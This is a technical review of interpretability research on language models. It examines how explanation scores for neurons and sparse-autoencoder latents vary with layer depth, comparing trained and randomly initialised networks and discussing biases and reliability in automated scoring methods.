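Gurnee and colleagues found output-focused neurons in GPT-2 models by looking only at the weights. They compared each neuron's output vector with the unembedding vector of every token. If a neuron has no special relation to the vocabulary, the similarities should roughly follow a bell curve. If it acts on a particular set of words, those words will lie far from the rest. Kurtosis measures how extreme such outliers are:

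kurtosis = average of ((x − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

where x is the similarity to one token, μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. Skew, which uses the third power, shows whether the outliers are mostly tokens that the neuron promotes or tokens that it suppresses.

The sets of tokens that late neurons promote or suppress include second-person pronouns and single-digit numbers. Suppression neurons typically appear in later layers than prediction neurons. One suppression neuron lowers the probability of every whole number between 1700 and 2050, a range that covers most of the years people write about. An activation-based explanation of this neuron would have to describe the contexts in which the model should not output a year, and those contexts may have little else in common.

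Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tracked kurtosis during the training of OLMo 2 7B. It was close to zero when the weights were random and rose sharply early in training. By the end of training, it was highest around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers. Other model families showed a similar pattern. Neurons that act on a narrow set of words are therefore common in both the middle and final layers of these networks.

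A neuron with several unrelated effects is harder to interpret because the top of its projected list shows only the strongest effects. Avrahamy and colleagues use a method called ROTATE to separate them. It starts from one of the neuron's weight vectors and searches for a nearby direction with higher kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far. It then hides the tokens that stand out in that direction and repeats the process, for a total of 50 searches. In a sample of Gemma neurons, 97% of the top tokens for these directions were outside the top 200 in the ordinary projection.

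ROTATE also works on the weights that determine when a neuron fires. A language model compared the resulting descriptions with Choi and colleagues' for 150 neurons in layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judging which better explained the neurons' activations. ROTATE's descriptions won 63–69% of the comparisons on moderately strong activations. Vocabulary-based methods can therefore improve descriptions of a neuron's inputs too, especially outside the top-activating passages that most explanations rely on.

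The method's success varied with depth in Llama but little in Gemma 2 2B. Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether text written to fit the description of a single direction activated the neuron more than other text did. In Gemma 2 2B, 43–47% of descriptions passed at each of five layers from 2 to 24. In Llama, about 50% passed at layers 4 and 8, 71% at layer 18 and 57% at layer 22. Random descriptions passed 17–25% of the time.

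### Describing both ends of the same latent

*From Input to Output* has the most direct layer-by-layer comparison of descriptions based on a latent's inputs and those based on its effects. It introduces DAFI, an agent that writes one description of the inputs, one of the effects, and a third that connects them. The researchers ran it on 250 residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, 50 from each of layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24.

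For the input score, a language model writes prompts that should activate the latent and closely related prompts that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of activating prompts that do activate the latent and the share of related prompts that leave it inactive.

To compute the output score, the agent amplifies the latent in text where it already fires, then keeps the tokens whose logits rose most and those whose logits fell most, up to 30 of each. The score is the share of the total rise that comes from tokens matching the description, minus a penalty for matching tokens that fell. In an invented example, the logit of "cute" rises by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, while "fierce" falls by 1. The description "affectionate words" matches "cute" and "lovely", so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Adjectives for animals" matches both of these and "fierce", so it scores (5 − 1)/6,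 or 0.67.

A language model also gives the connecting description a functional score from 1 to 5. A latent passes overall only if both input shares are at least 0.8, its output score is at least 0.5 and its functional score is at least 4. The agent can revise its descriptions for up to ten rounds. The table shows the scores before and after revision.

| Layer | Input score | Output score | Functional score | Latents that pass |
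|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.230 → 0.682 | 2.92 → 3.94 | 10% → 84% |
| 6 | 0.82 → 0.94 | 0.313 → 0.714 | 2.72 → 3.86 | 6% → 74% |
| 12 | 0.82 → 0.92 | 0.276 → 0.664 | 2.94 → 3.92 | 6% → 74% |
| 18 | 0.80 → 0.91 | 0.338 → 0.719 | 2.62 → 3.94 | 4% → 78% |
| 24 | 0.79 → 0.94 | 0.468 → 0.697 | 3.68 → 4.28 | 14% → 90% |

The first drafts had their highest input scores at layer 0 and their highest output scores at layer 24. The researchers also ran Gur-Arieh and colleagues' token-change method on 100 of the same latents and got a similar result. Its output score was 0.108 at layer 0 and 0.461 at layer 24, again with a dip at layer 12.

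Revision brought the output scores at all five layers to between 0.66 and 0.72, so most of the trend disappeared. This suggests that early latents have effects that words can describe, but that a first attempt often misses them. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks because the agent can also change the test by using different prompts, amplifying the latent at a different token or changing the strength. Like Choi and colleagues' best-of-25 scores, the final scores benefit from repeated attempts, and the layers with the lowest initial scores had the most room to improve. A second language model agreed with 87% of the pass decisions on output, but it judged the same evidence that the agent had selected.

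Layer 0's high input scores and Paulo and colleagues' survey, in which the earliest layers of Gemma 2 9B scored lowest, could both be right, because the two studies use different tests as well as different models and dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues check whether the explanation fits passages that activate the latent, while DAFI checks whether text that fits the explanation activates the latent. If a latent has many unrelated triggers, an explanation that names just one of them can get a perfect input score from DAFI but a detection score close to chance in Paulo and colleagues' test.

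The pattern in Gemma may not hold for other models. The researchers also ran DAFI on 100 latents from Qwen3 1.7B, 20 from each of five layers. Without experience carried over from Gemma, the agent's final output scores were 0.45 at layer 0, 0.18 at layer 7 and 0.57 at layer 27, the last layer. The last layer also had the highest input score, 0.85, compared with 0.82 at layer 0 and 0.66–0.70 at the three layers between. These differences are uncertain with so few latents per layer, but they are not evidence that late latents are hard to explain from their inputs.

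Of the 215 Gemma latents with good descriptions of both input and output, only 29% had the same concept in both. In 64%, the two concepts were different but related. For instance, a layer 12 latent fires on "tourism" and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. In the other 7%, the evidence supported no connection. One of these, a layer 0 latent, fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", so input and output concepts can differ in early layers too.

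### How much one-sided description explains

Some late units score badly because their explanations describe only the input, and the reputation latent is probably one of them. There is much less evidence that such units produce the trend for a whole layer.

The idea is most plausible for GPT-2 XL, where neuron scores fell with depth. Gurnee and colleagues found many late prediction neurons in smaller GPT-2 models, and activation-based explanations would probably miss what those neurons do. But the scores in GPT-2 XL probably fell most in the first few layers, well before the layers where prediction neurons become common. Scoring output-based descriptions of the same neurons at each layer would test the idea directly.

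In Gemma 2 9B, detection and fuzzing scores stayed roughly constant through the last layer, even though intervention scores rose. Later latents may more often affect the output in simple ways, but their inputs were not noticeably harder to describe on average.

Similarly, in DAFI, revising the descriptions of latents at layer 24 raised their input score from 0.79 to 0.94, close to the final score at layer 0. The input score depends only on when a latent fires, so better descriptions of the input removed most of the gap between the two layers. The low scores for these latents were due more to careless first drafts than to the lack of output-based descriptions. However, DAFI's test is lenient about missed triggers, so a stricter test might leave a larger gap.

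### What output-based descriptions miss

Output-based descriptions are also biased by depth, and a survey that used only them would probably make early units look less interpretable than they are. An early unit usually affects the output through many later layers, and its effect can depend heavily on the context. Vocabulary projection ignores those later layers, and for early units it often just lists the tokens that activated the unit. Interventions include the later layers, but Paulo and colleagues' intervention scores were low throughout the early part of the network.

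These descriptions also work only if a unit's effect can be expressed as a set of tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that this excludes units such as position neurons. It can also exclude units in the last few layers, where output methods should work best. Gurnee and colleagues found late neurons that make the output probabilities more or less even without favouring any particular token. Such a neuron can add a long vector to the residual stream that barely affects any token directly. The final rescaling step divides by the length of the whole stream, so every logit shrinks and the probabilities become more even. Projecting this neuron onto the vocabulary would produce a list of unrelated tokens that doesn't indicate its effect.

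Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that control how much an attention head attends to the first token in the text, which in practice turns the head on or off. The effect on the next word depends on what the head would otherwise have contributed, so a fixed list of words can't describe such a neuron, even though its function is simple.

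## Comparisons with randomly initialised networks

Scores may change with depth because training gives late units different functions from early ones. They could also change with depth in an untrained network, because its layers would still mix information between tokens and the text would still have patterns. Researchers can check for this by scoring units from a network with random weights in the same way.

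Suppose latents in a trained network have an average interpretability score of 0.90 in an early layer and 0.80 in a late one. If a randomly initialised copy has the same averages, the fall is not evidence that training made late latents more complicated. If the copy averages 0.90 in both layers, the fall probably does depend on training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a similar check in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of statistical tests. Such a correction doesn't help when a score is far above chance in both trained and random networks. Researchers had already used random networks to find this problem in saliency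 maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. The maps can still look plausible after the classifier's weights are randomised.

### Five versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAE latents from trained and randomly initialised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model.

| Version | Weights in the layers | Token embeddings |
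|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own starting weights | Pythia's own starting embeddings |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random | Learned |
| Control | Learned | New random noise for every token |

The researchers made the re-randomised versions by drawing new weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. Training changes the size of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. The step 0 version therefore differs from the trained model in scale as well as in what it has learned.

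In all versions except the control, a token has the same embedding every time it appears. In the control, each occurrence of "cat" gets a different random vector, so the activations contain no information about which words are in the text. Explanations based on the text should therefore do no better than chance.

The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B. These were TopK SAEs, which kept the 32 largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero, so differences in sparsity can't produce a depth trend here, though they might in Gemma's dictionaries. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions, or about 33,000 in the smallest model and 262,000 in the largest.

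Heap and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, then gave it the fuzzing test on those explanations. They report the results as AUC, where chance is 0.5.

### Similar scores without training

The trained and randomised versions had similar fuzzing scores, while the control scored close to chance, so the method does not give high scores to everything. Latents in the randomised networks did fire predictably, even though those networks had learned nothing from text.

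In the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, fuzzing and detection scores fell with depth in both the trained and randomised versions. In Pythia-1B, neither score fell overall. In Pythia-6.9B, fuzzing scores seemed to drop in the later layers, particularly in the trained version. This is the study's best sign that training makes late latents harder to explain, but the researchers sampled only every fourth layer of that model, with 100 latents in each.

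These results affect the interpretation of the shrinking lead that Cunningham and colleagues found in Pythia-70M. If latents become harder to explain with depth even in a randomised copy of that model, some of the shrinkage may be unrelated to what the model learned.

Scores also rose with model size in every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents in larger dictionaries are more specific, which makes them easier to classify. A larger model can therefore get higher scores simply because it has a larger dictionary.

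The main results held when the researchers used ten times as much training data for two of the models and varied the size of the dictionaries for another. But SAEs for Pythia-1B trained on only a million tokens scored slightly lower in the earliest layers than those trained on the usual 100 million, and their scores then fell sharply with depth. Undertrained dictionaries can therefore make scores fall with depth in a model where better-trained dictionaries show no overall fall.

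Poor reconstruction does not always lower the scores, though. With a dictionary only twice as wide as Pythia-1B's residual stream and four active latents per token, reconstruction was much worse but the scores were about the same.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the trained and random networks had different kinds of latents despite their similar scores. To test this, they measured token entropy, which is how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If p(v) is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on vocabulary token v, the formula is the same as for nonlocality, with tokens in place of text positions:

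H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

They computed the shares from the same top-activating examples that the explainer saw. A latent that fires only on "papers" has a single share of 1 and an entropy of 0 bits. If a latent fires equally on four tokens, each has a share of ¼, and the entropy is

−4 × ¼ × log₂(¼) = 2 bits

With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy would be about 1.4 bits, because most of the activation is on one token.

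Token entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise. It was high at every layer of the control, where latents cannot track particular tokens. The gap in token entropy between trained and randomised networks therefore grows with depth, a difference that does not appear in average fuzzing scores. The rise in trained models also fits the evidence from semantic regexes that later latents respond to broader categories.

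The published examples from Pythia-6.9B illustrate low entropy. In one randomised copy, a latent at layer 28 fires on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". Another, at layer 24, fires on "tasks". A layer 8 latent in the trained model fires on "Development" in phrases like "Economic Development", and also on "Authority" when it follows such a phrase.

Even latents this simple can get bad explanations. Llama's explanation of the "lat" latent was common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives in various contexts. Another latent's top examples all contained "Stark", but Llama's explanation was nouns for people or entities with authority. With a better explainer, the randomised networks might have scored even higher.

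Heap and colleagues also compared each latent's entropy with its fuzzing score in Pythia-6.9B. In the randomised versions, latents with higher entropy, meaning they fired on a wider range of tokens, tended to have lower scores. The relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some latents had both high entropy and high scores. These latents fire on many different tokens, but an explanation can state what those tokens have in common.

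Rising entropy could explain part of a fall in scores with depth in trained models, since latents with high entropy generally score lower. It can't explain the fall in the small randomised models, because entropy doesn't rise there. Each random layer may add an arbitrary mixture of the surrounding tokens to the residual stream, making the weaker activations less predictable. Entropy might not reflect this because it depends only on the strongest activations. If so, similar curves in trained and random networks would have different causes.

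Token entropy is also an imperfect measure of abstraction, because it ignores context. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text. A latent that fires on "the" only in mathematical writing has an entropy of 0 bits, the same as one that fires on every "the". Token entropy also treats forms of the same word as different tokens, so a latent that fires equally on "color" and "colors" has an entropy of 1 bit.

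### Why random networks have explainable latents

Heap and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The embeddings may already have sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may amplify or even create such structure.

Simple algebra shows how a layer could preserve structure. Suppose an input x combines a few active features z, each with its own direction in the matrix D, plus some noise ε:

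x = Dz + ε

Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

Multiplying x by W keeps the same features active but changes their directions from D to WD, so an SAE trained on Wx could still find them. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, which this algebra doesn't cover.

To test amplification, the researchers generated data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. They passed this data, and random noise with the same mean and spread, through a small MLP with random weights. SAEs trained on the inputs could reconstruct the structured data with much sparser activations than they needed for the noise. The difference was much smaller for the outputs, because the random MLP had made even the noise fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely. Word embeddings also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random MLP.

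Both explanations therefore have some support, and Heap and colleagues do not choose between them. They tested small MLPs without attention or a residual stream, so the tests leave out much of what happens in a transformer.

The control experiment suggests that sparse structure created by the layers would not be enough alone to produce good scores. An explanation can score well only if the text predicts when a latent fires, so the randomised networks' scores must depend on information about the text that survives from the embeddings. Because the embedding stays in the residual stream, part of the residual vector still identifies the current token at layer 28 of a random network, and an SAE can use that part to learn latents for individual tokens.

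### Tests that separate trained and random networks

Bricken and colleagues made a similar comparison two years earlier on a one-layer transformer. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained an SAE on the MLP activations. Anthropic's Claude wrote explanations of the latents and tested them by simulation. The median score was higher for the shuffled network than for the trained one.

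The shuffled network scored higher because it had more latents that fired on a single token. Many of these fired on that token even when their activation was weak, so they were very easy to predict. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained network scored higher, while those from the shuffled network scored about as low as neurons. The researchers themselves could not find sensible interpretations for these shuffled-network latents. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone provides.

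A test based on outputs also distinguished the trained network from the shuffled one. Claude used the explanations to choose between tokens that a latent makes more likely and random tokens. Its median accuracy was 0.74 for latents in the trained network and 0.5, or chance, for those in the shuffled one. Shuffling the weights breaks any connection between when a latent fires and how it affects the output. Repeating this test at each layer of a deeper network would help show which late latents have effects that depend on training.

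Board games allow a test that doesn't rely on explanations. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used language models trained on records of chess and Othello games. Researchers know what a good dictionary for such a model should contain, such as a latent for "there is a knight on F3". No single token in the record states this, so the network has to compute it from earlier moves. SAEs recovered the state of the board much less well from networks with random weights than from the trained networks.

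Random networks thus seem to do well on tests that single-token latents can pass, and badly on tests that require the network to have computed something. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* made a related argument about the first version of Heap and colleagues' paper, saying that single-token latents are the easiest to explain, so the similar scores reflect the evaluation method more than the quality of the SAEs.

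Heap and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with this. They claim only that high average scores are not enough to show that SAEs capture something extra from trained transformers, not that SAEs capture nothing extra. The paper's later title reflects this narrower claim. The first version was called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the ICLR 2026 version was called *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

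### Random dictionaries on trained networks

Training an SAE on a randomly initialised network tests whether high interpretability scores require a trained network, while applying a random SAE to a trained network tests whether they require a trained dictionary.

Paulo and colleagues tested a randomly initialised TopK SAE on a trained model. Its latents had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, and three quarters of them scored below 0.60. The median for the trained SAE was 0.76. They report these scores only for the experiment as a whole, so the results do not show whether the random baseline changes from layer to layer.

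Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised only part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent fires, and a decoder, which contains the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. In one version, the researchers started the decoder directions at random and kept them close to their starting values during training, while the encoder learned freely. GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations for 200 latents and judged which passages activated them. Its average accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

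This result is less surprising than it looks because a detection score depends only on when a latent fires, and the researchers had let the encoder learn when each latent should fire. When they froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The constraint on the decoder was also fairly loose, so the SAE could learn a lot while satisfying it. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

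| What is random | Study | Measure | Baseline | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network weights | Heap and colleagues | Fuzzing, AUC | Similar to trained | Far above the control |
| Embedding of every token | Heap and colleagues | Fuzzing, AUC | Near chance | Far above the control |
| Whole SAE | Paulo and colleagues | Fuzzing, median accuracy | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Decoder, kept near its random start | Korznikov and colleagues | Detection, mean accuracy | 0.88 | 0.90 |

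Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. If real dictionaries behave the same way, a survey of latents mostly covers a layer's common features, and layers with more rare features could look easier to explain than they are.

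Like Heap and colleagues, they present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not as a rejection of SAEs. Their experiments on language models covered two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, all between halfway and about three quarters of the way through the model, so the results don't show how scores change with depth.

### Randomising part of a network

Heap and colleagues' results cover only residual-stream latents in Pythia. They do not show whether neuron scores would fall in a randomly initialised GPT-2 XL, or whether a randomly initialised Gemma 2 9B would also have its lowest scores in the first few layers.

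Randomising a whole network also cannot show which layers are responsible for a trend. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other controls, including randomising a single block and using checkpoints from partway through training. Randomising only the block at layer 20, for example, could show how much that layer's scores depend on what the block adds and how much on what it receives from earlier layers through the residual stream. Checkpoints could show when a depth trend appears during training, and whether token entropy starts to rise with depth at the same time.

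## How the scoring method can create or hide a depth trend

Even if units were equally easy to explain at every depth, their scores could still show a trend. A score also depends on how often the unit fires, which passages the scorer sees and what it has to decide about them, and these can change from layer to layer. These changes can also hide a real trend.

### How often a unit fires

Suppose that a scorer using an explanation flags 90% of the tokens on which a unit is active, and wrongly flags 5% of the tokens on which it is inactive. If the unit is simply on or off, the correlation between the flags and its activity is

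(0.90 − 0.05) × √[p(1 − p) / q(1 − q)]

where p is the share of tokens on which the unit fires and q = 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) is the share that the scorer flags. For a unit that fires on 1% of tokens, q is 5.85%, and the correlation is 0.85 × √(0.0099/0.0551), or about 0.36.

| Unit fires on | Flags that are right | Correlation | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of tokens | 2% | 0.12 | 0.925 |
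| 1% of tokens | 15% | 0.36 | 0.925 |
| 10% of tokens | 67% | 0.75 | 0.925 |
| 50% of tokens | 95% | 0.85 | 0.925 |

The scorer's two error rates are the same in every row. The correlation is lower for rare units because they are inactive on most tokens, so false alarms outnumber correct flags. If early units fired on 10% of tokens and late units on 1%, average simulation scores on random text would fall from 0.75 to 0.36 even if the late units were no harder to explain.

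Balanced accuracy, here the average of 90% and 95%, doesn't change with the firing rate. A detection test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages would therefore show a flat curve. It would also hide that nearly all the flags for the rarest unit would be wrong on ordinary text.

Top-and-random scoring falls between the two. Cunningham and colleagues included five top fragments, so each latent was active on at least 5 of the 640 tokens they tested. With the same error rates, a latent that fires on 0.1% of ordinary text would score at least 0.32 instead of 0.12. This narrows the gap between rare and common units but does not close it.

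Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found a real case of this effect in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, when they used an improved version of Foote and colleagues' token graphs to explain latents from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Dictionaries with more latents, and fewer of them active at once, were generally easier to explain. The exception was a dictionary with 2,048 latents, 512 of them active on each token. It scored well because its average latent fired on a quarter of all tokens, which made the activations trivial to predict. Gao and colleagues treated the good scores as a flaw in the measure.

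Firing rates differ between layers in published dictionaries too. In the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues surveyed, an average of 30 latents were active per token at layer 0 and 66 at layer 6, so the average latent fired on 0.023% of tokens at layer 0 and 0.050% at layer 6. At rates this low, the correlation in the example above is roughly proportional to the square root of the firing rate, so this difference alone would raise the correlation by about half.

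Their detection and fuzzing tests avoid this distortion because they fix the number of activating passages. But the number of active latents may also change what each latent represents, and that number follows no consistent pattern across layers. In the wider dictionaries it peaks at layer 6. In the 16,000-latent dictionaries for the same residual stream, it is highest at layers 1 and 2, with 69 and 67 active latents, and drops to 37 at layer 3. Two surveys of the same model that use different dictionaries could therefore be distorted differently in the early layers.

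### Common tokens and missing contexts

Detection has a different bias, which affects explanations that name the right token but leave out its context. Suppose a latent fires on "is" only in technical writing, and its explanation is "the word 'is'". A scorer that applies this explanation literally accepts every activating passage. If "is" makes up 1% of all tokens, about 28% of random 32-token passages contain it, and the scorer wrongly accepts those too. Detection accuracy is then about 0.86.

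The effect of the same mistake depends on how common the token is. If the token makes up 5% of text, 81% of random passages contain it, and accuracy falls to 0.60. If it occurs once in 10,000 tokens, accuracy is almost perfect. Fuzzing accuracy would be close to perfect in all three cases, because the correct marks are on the named token and the wrong marks are nearly always on other words.

If latents at some depths respond to more common tokens, detection scores will be lower at those depths even if the explainer misses the context equally often at every depth. Fuzzing scores will not drop, but they also will not show that the explanations are incomplete.

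One of Paulo and colleagues' latents, from layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, had a fuzzing score of 0.90 and a detection score of 0.43, which is below chance. Its explanation described verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. The latent fires on "is" in a sentence about technically correct syntax. The scorer recognised the verbs when they were marked. But when it classified whole passages, it rejected passages where the latent was active and accepted others where the latent was inactive, including one about preventing "larger issues down the road".

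This bias cannot be the main cause of the low scores in Gemma's earliest layers, because fuzzing scores were low there as well.

### How far the scores agree

In Paulo and colleagues' comparison of 800 explanations, simulation had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing but only 0.44 with detection. Fuzzing and detection had a correlation of 0.73. Simulation and fuzzing both depend on finding the active token, while detection depends on recognising the kind of passage.

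Embedding scoring, which takes even less compute, makes the difference clearer. A small model converts the explanation and the passages into vectors, and the score is high if activating passages are closer to the explanation than other passages are. These scores had a correlation of 0.71 with detection scores but only 0.28 with simulation scores.

Two latents show how simulation and embedding scores can disagree. One, in layer 24, fires on words such as "plus", and its explanation described conjunctions and logical operators. It scored 0.73 on simulation, because the scorer could pick out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs, but 0.43 on embedding, because sentences containing "plus" have little else in common. The other, in layer 16, was explained as firing on words that indicate direction, movement or progression. It scored 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation. Most of its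 activating passages mentioned motion, but in one of them the simulator predicted activation on "waited" and missed the real activation in "to close down".

Part of the disagreement between scoring methods comes from weak scorers. On a set of 100 latents, replacing Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised the correlation of simulation scores with detection scores from 0.31 to 0.38, and with fuzzing scores from 0.69 to 0.75.

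Human ratings give no strong reason to rely on only one of these scores. When people rated how well the explanations of 81 latents fitted particular passages, their ratings correlated with fuzzing at 0.69, simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

The published correlations pool the 800 explanations from four layers, so they do not show whether the scores disagree more at some depths than at others.

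### Explanations that cover too much

An explanation that is too broad has high recall but low precision, because it predicts most of the unit's activations but also many that never happen. Gao and colleagues argue that Bills and colleagues' simulation score depends disproportionately on recall. In their example, which is similar to EleutherAI's, an explanation that covered every "stop" got a high score, although the unit fired only in phrases such as "don't stop".

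They expect this problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents are rarer and more specific. The same argument applies to depth. If later units depend on more context but the explainer still names only the token, a test that does not account for precision will give them the same scores as simpler early units. The average score would then stay flat with depth even though the explanations got worse.

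Tests miss low precision partly because they use random non-activating passages. Most of the latents in Paulo and colleagues' study are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage is unlikely to contain the relevant token. The scorer can then reject it without knowing anything about the context. A harder test could use passages that activate a similar latent. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which many explanations could not distinguish a latent from others like it.

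Gao and colleagues also provide direct evidence that the choice of measure can reverse a depth trend. They trained dictionaries at different layers of GPT-2 Small, each with 32,768 latents and 32 active on each token, so neither width nor sparsity varied. They then measured the dictionaries in three ways:

1. How well token graphs explained the latents.
2. How well the best single latent could do each of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying the language of a text.
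3. How few output tokens were affected when they switched off one latent.

Early layers scored higher on token graphs, and later layers scored higher on the other two measures. These results are compatible if early latents follow simpler token patterns while later ones more often match a concept people would name or have a narrow effect on the output. The token-graph result also shows that dictionaries do not always score low in the earliest layers.

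### What the explainer and scorer see

The choice of passages shown to the explainer also affects the score. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest activations, the median fuzzing score was 0.73, compared with 0.77 when they sampled evenly from the whole range. The explanations from top passages were better at ruling out non-activating text but missed more of the weak activations, which a test on top passages alone would not have detected.

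The difference was much larger for some latents, and not always in the same direction. For the latent in layer 8 that fires on "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy", sampling from the whole range raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95. For a latent in layer 32 that fires on descriptions of food, the explainer recognised the pattern from the top passages, and its explanation scored 0.89. With a sample from the whole range, it wrote a vague explanation about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57. Two latents are too few to show what is typical of their layers, but if weak activations are more confusing at some depths, the choice of sampling method will change the shape of the curve of score against depth.

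Short passages put units that depend on distant text at a disadvantage. Paulo and colleagues used 32-token passages and expected their method to do badly on latents active over longer contexts. Small changes in passage length made little difference to their median scores, but a median can stay the same while a minority of latents score much worse. Gao and colleagues trained and tested with 64-token contexts, which they thought might be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

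*From Input to Output* looked for what activates latents in Gemma 2 2B using the shortest possible context, presenting almost every token in the vocabulary, about 256,000, one at a time. One latent in layer 18 did not activate on any single token, but it activated on 39 tokens, including "soundness" and "flawless", when "Despite" was placed before them. The agent requested further scans with longer contexts for only five of 100 latents, all in layer 18. Single tokens therefore seemed enough at the other four layers, including layer 24, so the need for context did not simply increase with depth in this sample.

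### Repeating the test on the same latents

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much a latent's score changes when researchers make different but equally reasonable choices. They used one dictionary for layer 8 of Pythia-160M and one for layer 16 of Apertus-8B, a multilingual model. In each condition, Gemini Flash scored about 100 to 270 latents.

They calculated simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the explanation's concept. Purity is high if the passages that express the concept also activate the latent most.

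The researchers varied four things, one at a time:

- The text: the Pile, C4 (another collection of web text), Wikipedia or computer code.
- The draw: five random samples of ten passages from each latent's 100 strongest.
- The explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- The wording: the original explanation or one of three paraphrases.

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

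ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

If the variance between latents is 0.03 and the variance between repeated scores for the same latent is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. The researchers call a value of at least 0.75 good and one below 0.5 poor. An estimate near or below zero means the scores showed no consistent differences between latents. The table lists the result for Pythia first and Apertus second.

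| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Changing the passages had a large effect on every score, while rewording the explanation had little effect except on fuzzing. For one Pythia latent, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

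Low reliability across texts does not always indicate an error, since a latent can have different uses in different kinds of text. One latent's explanations were about bacteria and disease on three of the collections and about computer viruses on code. However, agreement was poor even between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections.

They conclude that fuzzing is unreliable in every condition, but their average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance. If nearly all latents score close to 0.5, scores vary little between latents, and the ICC will be low even when the measurement noise is small. Paulo and colleagues had a median of 0.76 and a much wider spread, so their fuzzing scores could be more reliable.

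### Average scores are steadier

A depth curve requires only reliable averages, and these were mostly steadier than the scores for individual latents. Across the five draws, van der Ben and colleagues' average detection scores stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 for Pythia and at about 0.60 for Apertus. Average fuzzing scores varied by about 0.01 or less.

Simulation and purity were the exceptions. Across the draws, the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 for Pythia and from −0.13 to 0.46 for Apertus. Average purity ranged from 0.30 to 0.62 for Pythia and from 0.28 to 0.61 for Apertus. Averaging over 239 Pythia latents should have reduced the random error to about 0.02 or less, so the draws must have differed in a way that affected many latents at once. The draws also ranked in nearly the same order in both models. The cause is unclear, but a survey that used a different draw for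 each layer could produce large differences between layers by accident.

These simulation scores may not be comparable with those in other studies. The published prompt has the model make one prediction per passage, while the standard method needs one per token. Ranking ten passages that all activate a latent strongly is a different task from finding the active tokens within them.

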